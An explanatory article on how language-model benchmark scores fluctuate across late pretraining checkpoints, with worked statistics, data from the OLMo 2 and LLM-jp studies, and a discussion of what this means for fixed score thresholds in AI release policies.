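# How much evaluation scores vary across late training checkpoints, and whether fixed release thresholds are meaningful

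## What is a late checkpoint, and what does a release threshold ask of it?

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. Training adjusts the weights slightly at each step, often for hundreds of thousands of steps, and the developer periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint or snapshot. Each checkpoint is a complete model that can be run and tested. Checkpoints from late in the same training run are very similar, but they often score differently on the same test, even when the usual measure of training progress has stopped changing.

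This matters mainly because developers usually release one checkpoint, and several of them have policies that tie release to test results. A policy with a fixed threshold of, say, 60% treats a model that scores 59% differently from one that scores 61%. If neighbouring checkpoints of a single run differ by that much, which side of the threshold a model falls on may depend partly on chance. How often that happens depends on quantities that researchers have measured mostly on open models with at most 32 billion weights. Much less is public about the leading developers' models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists the lack of public information about how developers build their systems among the main gaps in the evidence.

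### Training, loss and checkpoints

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't yet good at following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between these later stages, together called post-training, and testing until the model meets their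 specifications.

During pretraining the measure of progress is the training loss. At each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The training loss is the average over all positions in a batch of text. It falls steeply at first, then slowly, until the curve looks almost flat. The loss never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

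The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, which is called decay or annealing. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) describe a typical schedule in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*. They trained a model of about 32 billion weights on a trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.001, then lowered it to 0.00001, a hundredth of the peak, over the last 20% of the run.

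Developers choose how many checkpoints to save during a training run. Strictly, the late ones are those saved after the training loss has levelled off, but the loss usually keeps falling slowly, so there is no exact point at which they begin. Two studies each chose a window instead. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) examined a Japanese and English model with 13 billion weights, which was pretrained for about 494,000 steps and had 523 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. It treated the last 20% as the final stage because developers usually evaluate and select their models there. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used the last 30 checkpoints of each of the OLMo 2 models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI.

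Post-training also produces checkpoints. For the model in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft first trained a version that handled two kinds of code edit, then resumed reinforcement learning from that checkpoint to add a third. A checkpoint can thus be a finished product, the starting point for the next stage, or both. In reinforcement learning, a checkpoint is "late" if it comes after the average reward has flattened. Post-training checkpoints matter for release decisions because the release candidate (the checkpoint a developer intends to release) has normally been through every stage. But Nishida and colleagues studied only pretraining and left open whether the same instability persists after fine-tuning.

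### What a score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the usual score is the proportion the model gets right. *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that evaluators sometimes use this score to measure how well the model does on these particular questions, and sometimes to estimate how well it would do on the wider population of questions like them.

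Tests also differ in purpose. A capability test measures how well a model performs a task. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes capability tests from two other kinds. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and in safeguard tests the tester attacks the model to find weaknesses. "Safety test" here means either of these two. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is a safety score. A test of knowledge about dangerous viruses is a capability test, even though its result matters for safety.

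Suppose a checkpoint answers 240 of a test's 400 questions correctly, for a score of 60%. If the score rises to 63%, it has gained three percentage points, or just "points", although the number of correct answers has grown by 5%.

Suppose the developer tests five checkpoints in a row and gets scores of 58, 61, 60, 62 and 59%. The average is 60%. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, is about 1.6 points.

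The standard error is roughly how far a score might have moved if the test's makers had picked a different 400 questions of the same sort. NIST gives the common formula as the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first checkpoint's results have a standard deviation of about 0.49. Dividing by 20, the square root of 400, gives a standard error of 0.024, or 2.4 points.

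The error bar that developers often print beside a score estimates how much the score depends on the choice of questions, not how far it will move at the next checkpoint. All five checkpoints answered the same 400 questions, so an unusually easy selection would have raised all five scores. Heineman and colleagues distinguish the noise due to a test's sample size from the noise due to changes in the model during training. Their paper names BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, as a benchmark with little of the first and a lot of the second, so the error bar is no substitute for testing several checkpoints.

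### Why a flat loss does not mean flat scores

The loss is an average over all the text in a batch, most of which is unrelated to any given test. A test score counts correct answers to a few hundred or a few thousand questions, with no partial credit.

Suppose the model gives 51% probability to the right answer on a multiple-choice question and 49% to a wrong one, so it is marked correct. A thousand steps later the two probabilities have swapped, and it is marked wrong. The loss on that answer has risen from 0.67 to 0.71, a change too small to notice in an average over millions of tokens, but the score on our 400-question test has dropped by a quarter of a point. If ten more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the score would drop by two and a half points.

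Nishida and colleagues tracked individual questions from three Japanese test sets while training their 13-billion-weight model. Some questions settled, but many kept switching between right and wrong long after the early part of training. The researchers suggest that these switches add up to the ups and downs in the overall score. That is plausible, but they based it on plots of a few sampled questions and did not measure how much of the movement it explains. Heineman and colleagues found that the scores of one-billion-weight models on ARC Challenge, a set of roughly 1,200 school science questions, varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of training, a net difference of about 20 questions between the best checkpoint and the worst.

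If all-or-nothing scoring causes some of the variation, a measure that keeps the underlying probabilities should change more smoothly between checkpoints. One such measure is bits per byte, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Heineman and colleagues compared it with ordinary scoring by dividing the gap between the best and worst models by the noise among late checkpoints. For small models, switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Smoother scores explain only part of the gain, because models this small solve hardly any mathematics problems outright and their ordinary scores barely differ. But *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that, for models of 153 million to 1.5 billion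 weights, accuracy on single tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, especially in the small models, and that bits per byte generally gives smoother curves. However, release policies are usually about whether a model can do the task, which bits per byte doesn't measure directly.

Models with nearly the same training loss can get different evaluation scores. Agrusa and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, and the final training losses differed by at most about 0.06%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.9% of the highest. On the harder MMLU-Pro it was 6.3%, or nearly three points on a score of about 45. The 0.06% figure somewhat understates the difference in loss, because part of the loss is unpredictability that no model can remove. The comparison is also between the ends of separate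 runs, not neighbouring checkpoints within one run. Still, the models would have looked nearly identical from their losses alone, and the true variation may well be larger, since there were only three runs.

Average loss can also hide a lasting difference in what a model learns. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with pretraining in a 4-bit number format. In one setting, the 4-bit format raised the loss by only 0.47%, yet the model needed about 1.25 times as many exposures to learn a rare fact as it did with ordinary pretraining, even at equal loss. So when the loss curve is flat, scores may be fluctuating around a steady level, or they may be following a trend, a lasting rise or fall in a specific ability that too little of the text depends on for the change to show in the loss.

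### What a threshold is about

A release threshold is a score, set in advance by a policy, at which the policy requires safeguards, further review or no release. These requirements apply when a dangerous-capability score is too high, or when a safety score, such as the rate of refusing harmful requests, is too low. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that most existing policies describe the dangerous capability in words. A number is needed when someone has to decide which test result counts as having that capability.

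When a developer announces that "the model" scored below the threshold, the claim could be about the checkpoint it plans to release. That checkpoint is a single file of weights, so the claim would cover only that file's behavior.

It could also be a claim about the training run, which is the whole path the weights took and every checkpoint along it. The difference matters in practice when the developer may go back to a different checkpoint or continue training from the last one.

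The claim could instead be about the recipe, which is the data, the model design, the learning-rate schedule and the other instructions a developer can follow again. A second run of the same recipe, with different random starting weights or the data in a different order, gives a different model. To see what such changes do, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models with one billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The seed spread is the standard deviation of a score across such runs.

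Checkpoint spread is the standard deviation of a score across the late checkpoints of one run, after removing any trend. How it affects a claim depends on whether the claim is about the checkpoint, the run or the recipe, and a policy that refers only to "the model" leaves that unclear.

To judge a threshold, a reader needs to know how large the spread is, what causes it, and how far the score is from the threshold. In the example above, the average of 60%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, is more than three standard deviations from a threshold of 65%. It is less than one from a threshold of 61%, which two of the five checkpoints had already reached. The cause matters because it affects what to expect from the next checkpoint. If the five scores had come in the order 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, their standard deviation would still be 1.6 points, but all of it would be trend. The checkpoint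 spread would be zero, and the sensible guess for the next checkpoint would be 63%.

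## How is the spread of scores across checkpoints measured?

Late scores usually contain both a trend and some movement back and forth, and the common measures treat these two things differently. Ten invented scores, in percent, from consecutive late checkpoints on the same 400-question test will serve to compare them:

56.5, 58.5, 59, 58, 61, 60, 60.5, 62, 63, 61.5

The average is 60%. The scores drift upwards, though three of the nine steps go down.

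### Standard deviation and signal-to-noise ratio

Heineman and colleagues define noise as the relative standard deviation of the last n checkpoints. If the scores are m₁ to mₙ and their average is m̄, then

s = √[ ((m₁ − m̄)² + … + (mₙ − m̄)²) / (n − 1) ]

relative standard deviation = s / m̄

The squared distances of our ten scores from 60 add up to 36. So s is √(36/9), or 2 points, and the relative standard deviation is 2/60, or 3.3%.

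The spread across late checkpoints was chosen as the measure because it takes little extra compute, since the developer already has the checkpoints. The alternatives were to train many models with different starting weights or data orders, or to test every checkpoint of a run. For models with one billion weights, benchmarks that were noisy across late checkpoints were also noisy by the other three measures, with R² values of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.95 (1 would mean that one measure predicts the other perfectly). The late-checkpoint spread is therefore good evidence of which benchmarks are noisier, but the standard deviations aren't necessarily equal, so it can't be used directly as the spread between models trained from different starting weights.

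Another way to compare sources of variation is to split the total variance into shares. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this for tests of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. On one test, differences between designs accounted for 78% of the variance, differences between snapshots for 22%, and random seeds for almost none. But these shares depend on how different the designs are. With four very similar designs, the snapshots' share would have been larger even if scores had varied no more from one snapshot to another.

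Dividing the standard deviation by the mean helps when comparing tests with different scales, but it can mislead for thresholds. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the relative standard deviation is about 1%. If the same results are reported as the share of requests the model complies with, the mean is 2% and the relative standard deviation is 50%. Thresholds are set in points, so the spread is easier to use in points too.

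A bigger problem is that s doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so Heineman and colleagues' formula counts a steady climb over the last 30 checkpoints as noise.

The ratio they used to compare bits per byte with ordinary scoring is their signal-to-noise ratio:

signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) / average of the models' scores

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / relative standard deviation

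If comparable models score between 50% and 70%, with an average of 60%, the signal is 20/60 and the ratio for our series is 10. The ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. Including one unusually weak model would raise it without making our ten scores any steadier.

The ratio is meant for choosing tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's next model family, describes using it with the final 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and ten outside models. The developers dropped some benchmarks and took CruxEval, a test of predicting what code will do, out of the average because it was too noisy, although it measured something the other tests didn't. A release policy may face the same problem, since a noisy test may be the only one for a particular danger. In that case the score's distance from the threshold matters, and the gap between the best and worst models doesn't measure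 that distance.

The name "signal-to-noise ratio" is also confusing because it has more than one definition, and the same ten scores can have a ratio of 10 or 30 depending on which is used. The 30 is the mean divided by the standard deviation, as defined in *Signal to Noise Ratio*, a page from NIST's statistics software manual. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), about a small Hindi model, uses that definition across checkpoints, while *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses it across runs with different random seeds.

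### Measures that depend on the order

Nishida and colleagues measure how far the score moves from one checkpoint to the next. Their mean total variation is the average size of a step, up or down:

mean total variation = (|m₂ − m₁| + |m₃ − m₂| + … + |mₙ − mₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

The nine steps in our series add up to 12 points, so the mean total variation is 1.33 points. This measure counts a steady climb as variation. It can also stay low when a score swings widely over dozens of checkpoints, because each step is small.

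The total variation in Heineman and colleagues' appendix starts from the same steps but subtracts the net improvement:

total variation = mean total variation − (mₙ − m₁) / (n − 1)

Our series rises by 5 points from start to finish, which leaves (12 − 5)/9, or 0.78 points. A steady climb now gives zero, as it should, but a steady fall counts twice because subtracting a negative number adds to the total. Our series in reverse order would give (12 + 5)/9, or 1.89 points, even though the changes between checkpoints are the same size. Subtracting the absolute value of the net change corrects this when a safety score is getting worse.

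Both of these measures can miss changes that cancel out. On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. If the next checkpoint always answers "no", it also scores 50%, so the total variation is zero. *Olmo 3* dropped BoolQ, a yes-no reading test, because of a similar pattern in which models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

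To catch such changes, Nishida and colleagues also compare the outputs themselves. Their instability score is

instability score = average of (1 − similarity between one checkpoint's output and the next checkpoint's)

taken over all questions and all neighbouring pairs of checkpoints. For multiple-choice questions, the similarity is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so the "yes" and "no" checkpoints would get the highest possible instability score, 1.

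We can't calculate the instability score from our ten scores alone, because they don't show which answers changed. They only give a minimum. If the average step is 1.33 points, an average of at least 1.33% of the answers must have changed per step. If 40 out of 400 answers changed per step, the instability score would be 0.10. A high instability score isn't always a problem, because swapping one wrong answer for another raises it, and rewording a correct answer can too.

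### Kendall's rank correlation

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, measure stability by how consistently later checkpoints score higher than earlier ones. They take every possible pair of checkpoints and count the pairs in which the later one did better. Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = (pairs in which the later score is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

Kendall's τ runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs. In our series the later checkpoint scored higher in 39 of them and lower in 6, so τ is (39 − 6)/45, or 0.73.

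τ depends on how strong the trend is as well as on how much the scores vary around it. Madaan and colleagues, who call it monotonicity, trained ten 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their starting weights and tested 21 checkpoints of each. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the seed spread was only 0.57 points, but τ was 0.09 because the models were still guessing and their scores weren't improving. On COPA, a 100-question test of cause and effect, the seed spread was 2.15 points and τ was 0.56. Using τ alone would make MMLU look like the less stable test.

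A τ near zero is not a concern late in training, when the score may have stopped improving. At that stage, τ is more useful for checking for a trend. For ten independent scores with no trend, τ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a value of 0.73 would be very unusual.

### Separating the trend from the noise

The simplest way to remove a trend is to fit a straight line to the scores and measure how far they fall from it. For our series, the best-fitting line rises by 0.59 points per checkpoint. The remaining distances from the line are the residuals, and their standard deviation is

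checkpoint spread = √[ (sum of squared residuals) / (n − 2) ] = √(6.90 / 8) = 0.93 points

The divisor is n − 2 because the line's height and slope are both estimated from the data. The checkpoint spread around the line is less than half the original 2 points, so the signal-to-noise ratio, as Heineman and colleagues define it, rises from 10 to about 21. If scores kept rising at the line's slope, another five checkpoints would add three points.

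Subtracting a moving average instead of a straight line distorts the noise that remains, because the average partly follows it. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) tested whether the random part of an image classifier's loss was related from one pass through the training data to the next. Subtracting a five-point moving average left a seemingly strong correlation of about −0.30, but pure random noise gave the same value under the same treatment. With a straight line, the correlation was −0.025, against about −0.02 for pure noise. The moving average also removes a fifth of the noise variance, so it makes the spread look smaller than it is.

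The other approach doesn't need a line. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, and the average size of a normally distributed difference is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives

mean absolute difference ≈ 1.13 × standard deviation

Factory quality control uses the same relation. iSixSigma's *Preparing Individuals Charts* gives the divisor as 1.128 and warns that trends inflate the ordinary standard deviation. Dividing our mean step of 1.33 points by 1.128 gives an estimate of 1.18 points, close to the 0.93 estimated from the line. If there is definitely no trend, the ordinary standard deviation is better because it uses the data more fully.

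Comparing the mean step with the overall standard deviation also gives a quick test of whether the scores are independent draws around a fixed level. In our series the ratio is only 0.67, far below the 1.13 expected for such draws, so the scores can't plausibly be that. A low ratio could come from a trend or from neighbouring checkpoints having similar scores for some other reason. Repeating the comparison on the residuals from a straight trend helps to tell which. The ratio rises to 1.27, well within what chance would produce with ten scores, so a straight trend is enough to explain the low value.

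Fitting a straight line to the scores doesn't always separate trend from noise. If scores climb quickly and then flatten, part of the trend stays in the residuals. A score that wanders at random can also show a convincing slope over ten checkpoints, even though the next step is as likely to be down as up. Plotting the scores and checking a longer stretch of training is the best protection against both mistakes.

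### Why closely spaced checkpoints count for less

Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. If only a few training steps separate them, the weights have hardly changed and most of the answers will be the same. The spread of scores across thirty such checkpoints is therefore a poor measure of how much scores vary over a longer stretch of training.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, when neighbouring values are correlated, n of them determine an average only as well as a smaller number of independent ones:

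effective number = n / (1 + 2 × (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …))

where R₁ is the correlation between neighbours, R₂ the correlation between values two places apart, and so on. Suppose R₁ is 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step. The sum is 1, the divisor is 3, and 30 checkpoints count as 10. For estimating a standard deviation the loss is smaller, because the squares of the correlations take their place, and the 30 count as about 18.

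Correlation also makes the spread itself look too small. With the same correlations, five neighbouring checkpoints would show on average only 69% of the true variance, because the score hasn't had time to move through its full range. Fluid-flow simulations have the same problem, and treating their correlated values as independent makes the error bars too narrow (*A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence*, 2025).

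Spacing the checkpoints further apart reduces the correlation but gives the model more time to improve or get worse between them. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026), a study of image-generating models, used 20 consecutive checkpoints to keep longer-term changes out of its measure of local variation. It measured weights, not test scores, but the same trade-off applies.

Heineman and colleagues assume that scores from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are independent when they calculate how many checkpoints are needed. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption about the noise in the weights. Independence may be a reasonable approximation at such spacings, and the image classifier's loss supports it for that model. But a developer should check it by calculating the correlation between neighbouring residuals before relying on the intervals below.

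### How many checkpoints are enough?

A standard deviation calculated from a few scores is itself very uncertain. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the true value lies within the following range with 95% confidence, as a multiple of the measured one:

| Checkpoints | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
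| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.16 |

If five checkpoints have a measured spread of 1 point, the true spread could be nearly 3 points. Fitting a line makes the estimate slightly more uncertain, because it leaves less information for estimating the spread. For our ten scores, the measured spread is 0.93 points, but the true spread could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.8.

Heineman and colleagues arrive at a more encouraging answer. They ask how many checkpoints it takes for the measured standard deviation to have a 95% chance of being within one true standard deviation of the correct value, and conclude that nine is the minimum. The condition they print is

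P( χ² with n − 1 degrees of freedom < 4(n − 1) ) > 0.95

where χ² is the distribution that the sum of squared deviations follows, after division by the true variance. But two checkpoints already satisfy it: with n = 2 the probability is 0.954. Nine is the correct minimum for a tolerance of half a standard deviation, so they may have calculated with that and printed the other. The printed tolerance is too loose to be of much use anyway, since it accepts any estimate between zero and twice the true value.

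They also tested this on real scores by repeatedly drawing 5, 10 or 20 of the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B at random and comparing the standard deviation of each draw with that of all 30. For 34 of 39 benchmarks, they judged 20 checkpoints enough to come within 20% of the full value. This test overstates the precision of 20 checkpoints, because each draw of 20 contains two-thirds of the scores it is compared with, and the overlap brings the two standard deviations closer together. With 20 new, independent checkpoints, the chance of coming within 20% of the true standard deviation is about 78%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 50 checkpoints.

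Developers can sometimes use that many checkpoints. The last 20% of Nishida and colleagues' 13-billion-weight run contains about 100. For the OLMo 2 13B run, Heineman and colleagues report 30 in their paper and 50 in their blog post about it, though 50 would give only a modestly more precise estimate than 30. For a first estimate, 20 well-spaced checkpoints are enough if the developer also reports the interval.

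A single outlying checkpoint can make the estimate of spread unreliable. In the test with random draws, five checkpoints gave an estimate within the loose tolerance 83% of the time for MMLU, compared with 99% or more for nearly every other individual benchmark. The chance that five checkpoints drawn from 30 leave out one particular checkpoint is 25/30, which is also 83%. One of the 30 therefore probably had a score far from the rest, which made the estimate much too high whenever a draw included it. Such a score might come from a fault in the test run or from a real change in the model, and retesting that checkpoint would be a first step toward finding out which.

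## How large is the spread at the end of pretraining?

On most standard benchmarks, scores from the last checkpoints of a pretraining run have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 2 points. Most of the public evidence comes from Heineman and colleagues, who measured the open OLMo 2 models, and Nishida and colleagues, who measured LLM-jp, an open family of Japanese and English models. Neither group removed the trend in scores over training from its figures, so the spread around that trend would be somewhat smaller.

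### The OLMo 2 measurements

Heineman and colleagues tested the last 30 pretraining checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models with roughly 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B below). The checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart. The 1B model's last pretraining checkpoint came after 1,907,359 steps and about 4 trillion tokens, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026), which reports on another small open model and retested this one for comparison. For the 1B model, the 30 checkpoints therefore span about 61 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the run, so there was little time for a trend to build up.

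The table gives the relative standard deviation for 13 of the benchmarks, in percent. The last two columns convert the 13B figures to points.

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B | 13B mean score (%) | 13B spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 81 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 84 | 0.3 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 51 | 0.3 |
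| MMLU-Pro (harder exam) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 23 | 0.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 80 | 0.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 65 | 0.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-no reading) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 84 | 1.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 65 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 36 | 1.3 |
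| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 25.0 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 7 | 0.5 |
| MATH 500 (500 of these problems) | 53.9 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 8.9 | 6 | 0.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 32 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 25.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 22 | 1.3 |

The mean scores can be calculated from another part of the same paper, which reports the errors in predicting the 13B model's scores from those of smaller models, both in points and as a percentage of the true score. For GSM8K the error was 7.46 points, or 20.55% of the true score, so the true score was about 36.3%. The spread is 3.7% of that, or 1.3 points.

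Converting relative standard deviations to points changes which tests look unsteady. MATH 500 has by far the largest relative standard deviation at every size, but the 13B model solved only about 6% of the problems, and its score moved by less than a point. The HumanEval score moved most, by 2 points, or about three of the test's 164 problems. The TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores hardly moved.

These are standard deviations, and the gap between the best and worst checkpoints is much larger. Thirty normally distributed scores span about four standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 1.3 points on GSM8K means a gap of about five points between the best and worst of 30 checkpoints, and 2 points on HumanEval means a gap of about eight. The 1.7-point range on ARC Challenge at 1B, mentioned earlier, corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. The table implies a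 slightly larger standard deviation for that model, at least 0.5 points even if it was only guessing among four answers. Heineman and colleagues also trained other 1B models, so the range may belong to one of those.

For the 32B model, the GSM8K score at the end of pretraining was 56.2%, which again gives a spread of 1.3 points. The coding figures are rougher because they rely on scores from after a further stage of training and from a different test set-up. *Olmo 3* lists the finished 32B model at 29.4% on HumanEval and 37.1% on MBPP, which would put the spreads at about 1.1 and 1.7 points. The same calculation for MATH 500 gives 2.8 points, which is almost certainly too high because the further stage was aimed partly at mathematics and raised the score used in the calculation.

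Question format matters too. The 13B model's 51% on MMLU is well below the 63% it gets when it chooses between lettered options. The 51% probably comes from the other common format, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Heineman and colleagues used both formats because small models score no better than chance with lettered options. A spread measured in one format should not be applied to a policy that uses the other.

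Little of the movement in multiple-choice scores between checkpoints is measurement noise. *OPEN-1B* retested the last pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B and got 26.9% on MMLU, exactly the published figure. If the same weights give the same score, a different score at the next checkpoint comes from a change in the weights. This is less certain for tests where the model writes out its answer, because many set-ups choose each word partly at random.

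### An average that varies more than its parts

In the OLMo 2 results, the 5.6% relative standard deviation for the 32B model's average over all knowledge tasks is inconsistent with the figures for individual tasks in the same table. The most variable knowledge task, OpenBookQA, has a relative standard deviation of only 2.1%, and an average over the same checkpoints can't vary more than its most variable task. Even if every task rose and fell together, the average would vary only as much as a typical task, and normally some of the movements cancel.

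BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems that the table leaves out, can't explain the 5.6% spread in the average by itself. The average covers 19 tasks, which the paper's other results suggest are the 18 in the table plus BBH. If the average score was about 65%, as it was at 13B, then 5.6% is 3.6 points. The 18 listed tasks could account for about 0.5 points of that if they all moved together, leaving 3.1 for BBH. Because BBH makes up only a nineteenth of the average, its standard deviation would have to be 59 points, but the largest that 30 scores between 0 and 100 can have is 51.

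A single bad value could explain the standard deviation of 3.6 points. If 29 averages are equal and one differs by d, the standard deviation of all 30 is d/√30, so one checkpoint's average would have to be about 20 points away from the others. Missing results could easily cause this, since the average would fall by about 20 points if 6 of the 19 scores were missing at one checkpoint and the software counted them as zeros. The figures for individual tasks would still look normal if they used only the scores that existed.

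The 7B results support this explanation. The knowledge average has a relative standard deviation of 4.9%, again higher than that of any listed task, and it shows the same sign of an outlying checkpoint that MMLU showed when Heineman and colleagues drew checkpoints at random. If one extreme score dominates the standard deviation of 30 checkpoints, a draw of 20 that includes it overestimates the standard deviation by about 22%, and a draw that misses it gives a large underestimate. Either way, the error is more than 20%. For the knowledge average, 85% of the draws had errors that large, compared with 12% or fewer for almost every individual task.

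MMLU is itself an average of 57 subjects, so missing results could have affected it in the same way. That would explain why its relative standard deviation is 2.3% at 7B and 1.2% at 32B but only 0.6% at 13B. Heineman and colleagues have published the underlying scores, so anyone can look for the checkpoint responsible. Until someone does, the individual tasks are a better guide to the spread than the averages, and MMLU's 13B figure is a better guide than its 7B and 32B figures.

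### Noise compared with the differences between models

At each size, Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio using at least eight open models trained with about the same amount of computation. These are the ratios for nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
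| ARC Challenge | 9.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Minerva MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| HumanEval | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The ratio can fall even when scores stay equally steady. HellaSwag's relative standard deviation was 0.3% at 7B, 13B and 32B, but its ratio fell from 23.9 to 8.2 because the test became too easy and the strongest and weakest models scored closer together. MBPP's ratio rose with model size. At 1B it was below 1, so the standard deviation across one model's late checkpoints was larger than the gap between the strongest and weakest models. MBPP became useful only once models could write some of the programs.

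At 32B, HumanEval's ratio of 3.2 means the best and worst comparable models were about three standard deviations apart. Two late checkpoints of the same model differ by a little over one standard deviation on average, about a third of that gap. A developer who compares one checkpoint from each of two similar models on HumanEval can easily rank them in the wrong order.

### The LLM-jp measurements

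Nishida and colleagues used a longer window, the final 20% of training, which for their 13B model covers about 99,000 steps. The overall score averaged 47.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Individual categories varied more:

| Category | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50.7 | 2.9 |
| Entity linking | 40.3 | 2.5 |
| Basic language analysis | 62.1 | 2.2 |
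| Exam questions | 54.7 | 2.1 |
| Natural language inference | 62.5 | 1.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 82.0 | 1.7 |
| Question answering | 57.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 26.1 | 0.5 |

The overall score is steadier because the categories don't rise and fall together, so their fluctuations partly cancel. If the eight were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, close to the 0.6 reported. A plain average of the eight would be 54.5%, so the overall score must include other tasks, and this comparison is only approximate. A release policy that used an overall score would benefit from the cancelling, but one with a separate threshold for each danger would not.

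Most of these figures are larger than those for OLMo 2 13B, and the longer window is a likely reason. Nishida and colleagues also tested models made by averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints. If scores varied independently from one checkpoint to the next, averaging two checkpoints should cut the variation from 2.9 points to about 2.1, and averaging more should cut it further. But the multiple-choice category still varied by 2.3 to 2.5 points at several averaging window sizes, so much of its variation must have lasted over many checkpoints, either as a steady trend or as long swings. A developer choosing between two neighbouring checkpoints would see less of this variation than one choosing between checkpoints 50,000 steps apart.

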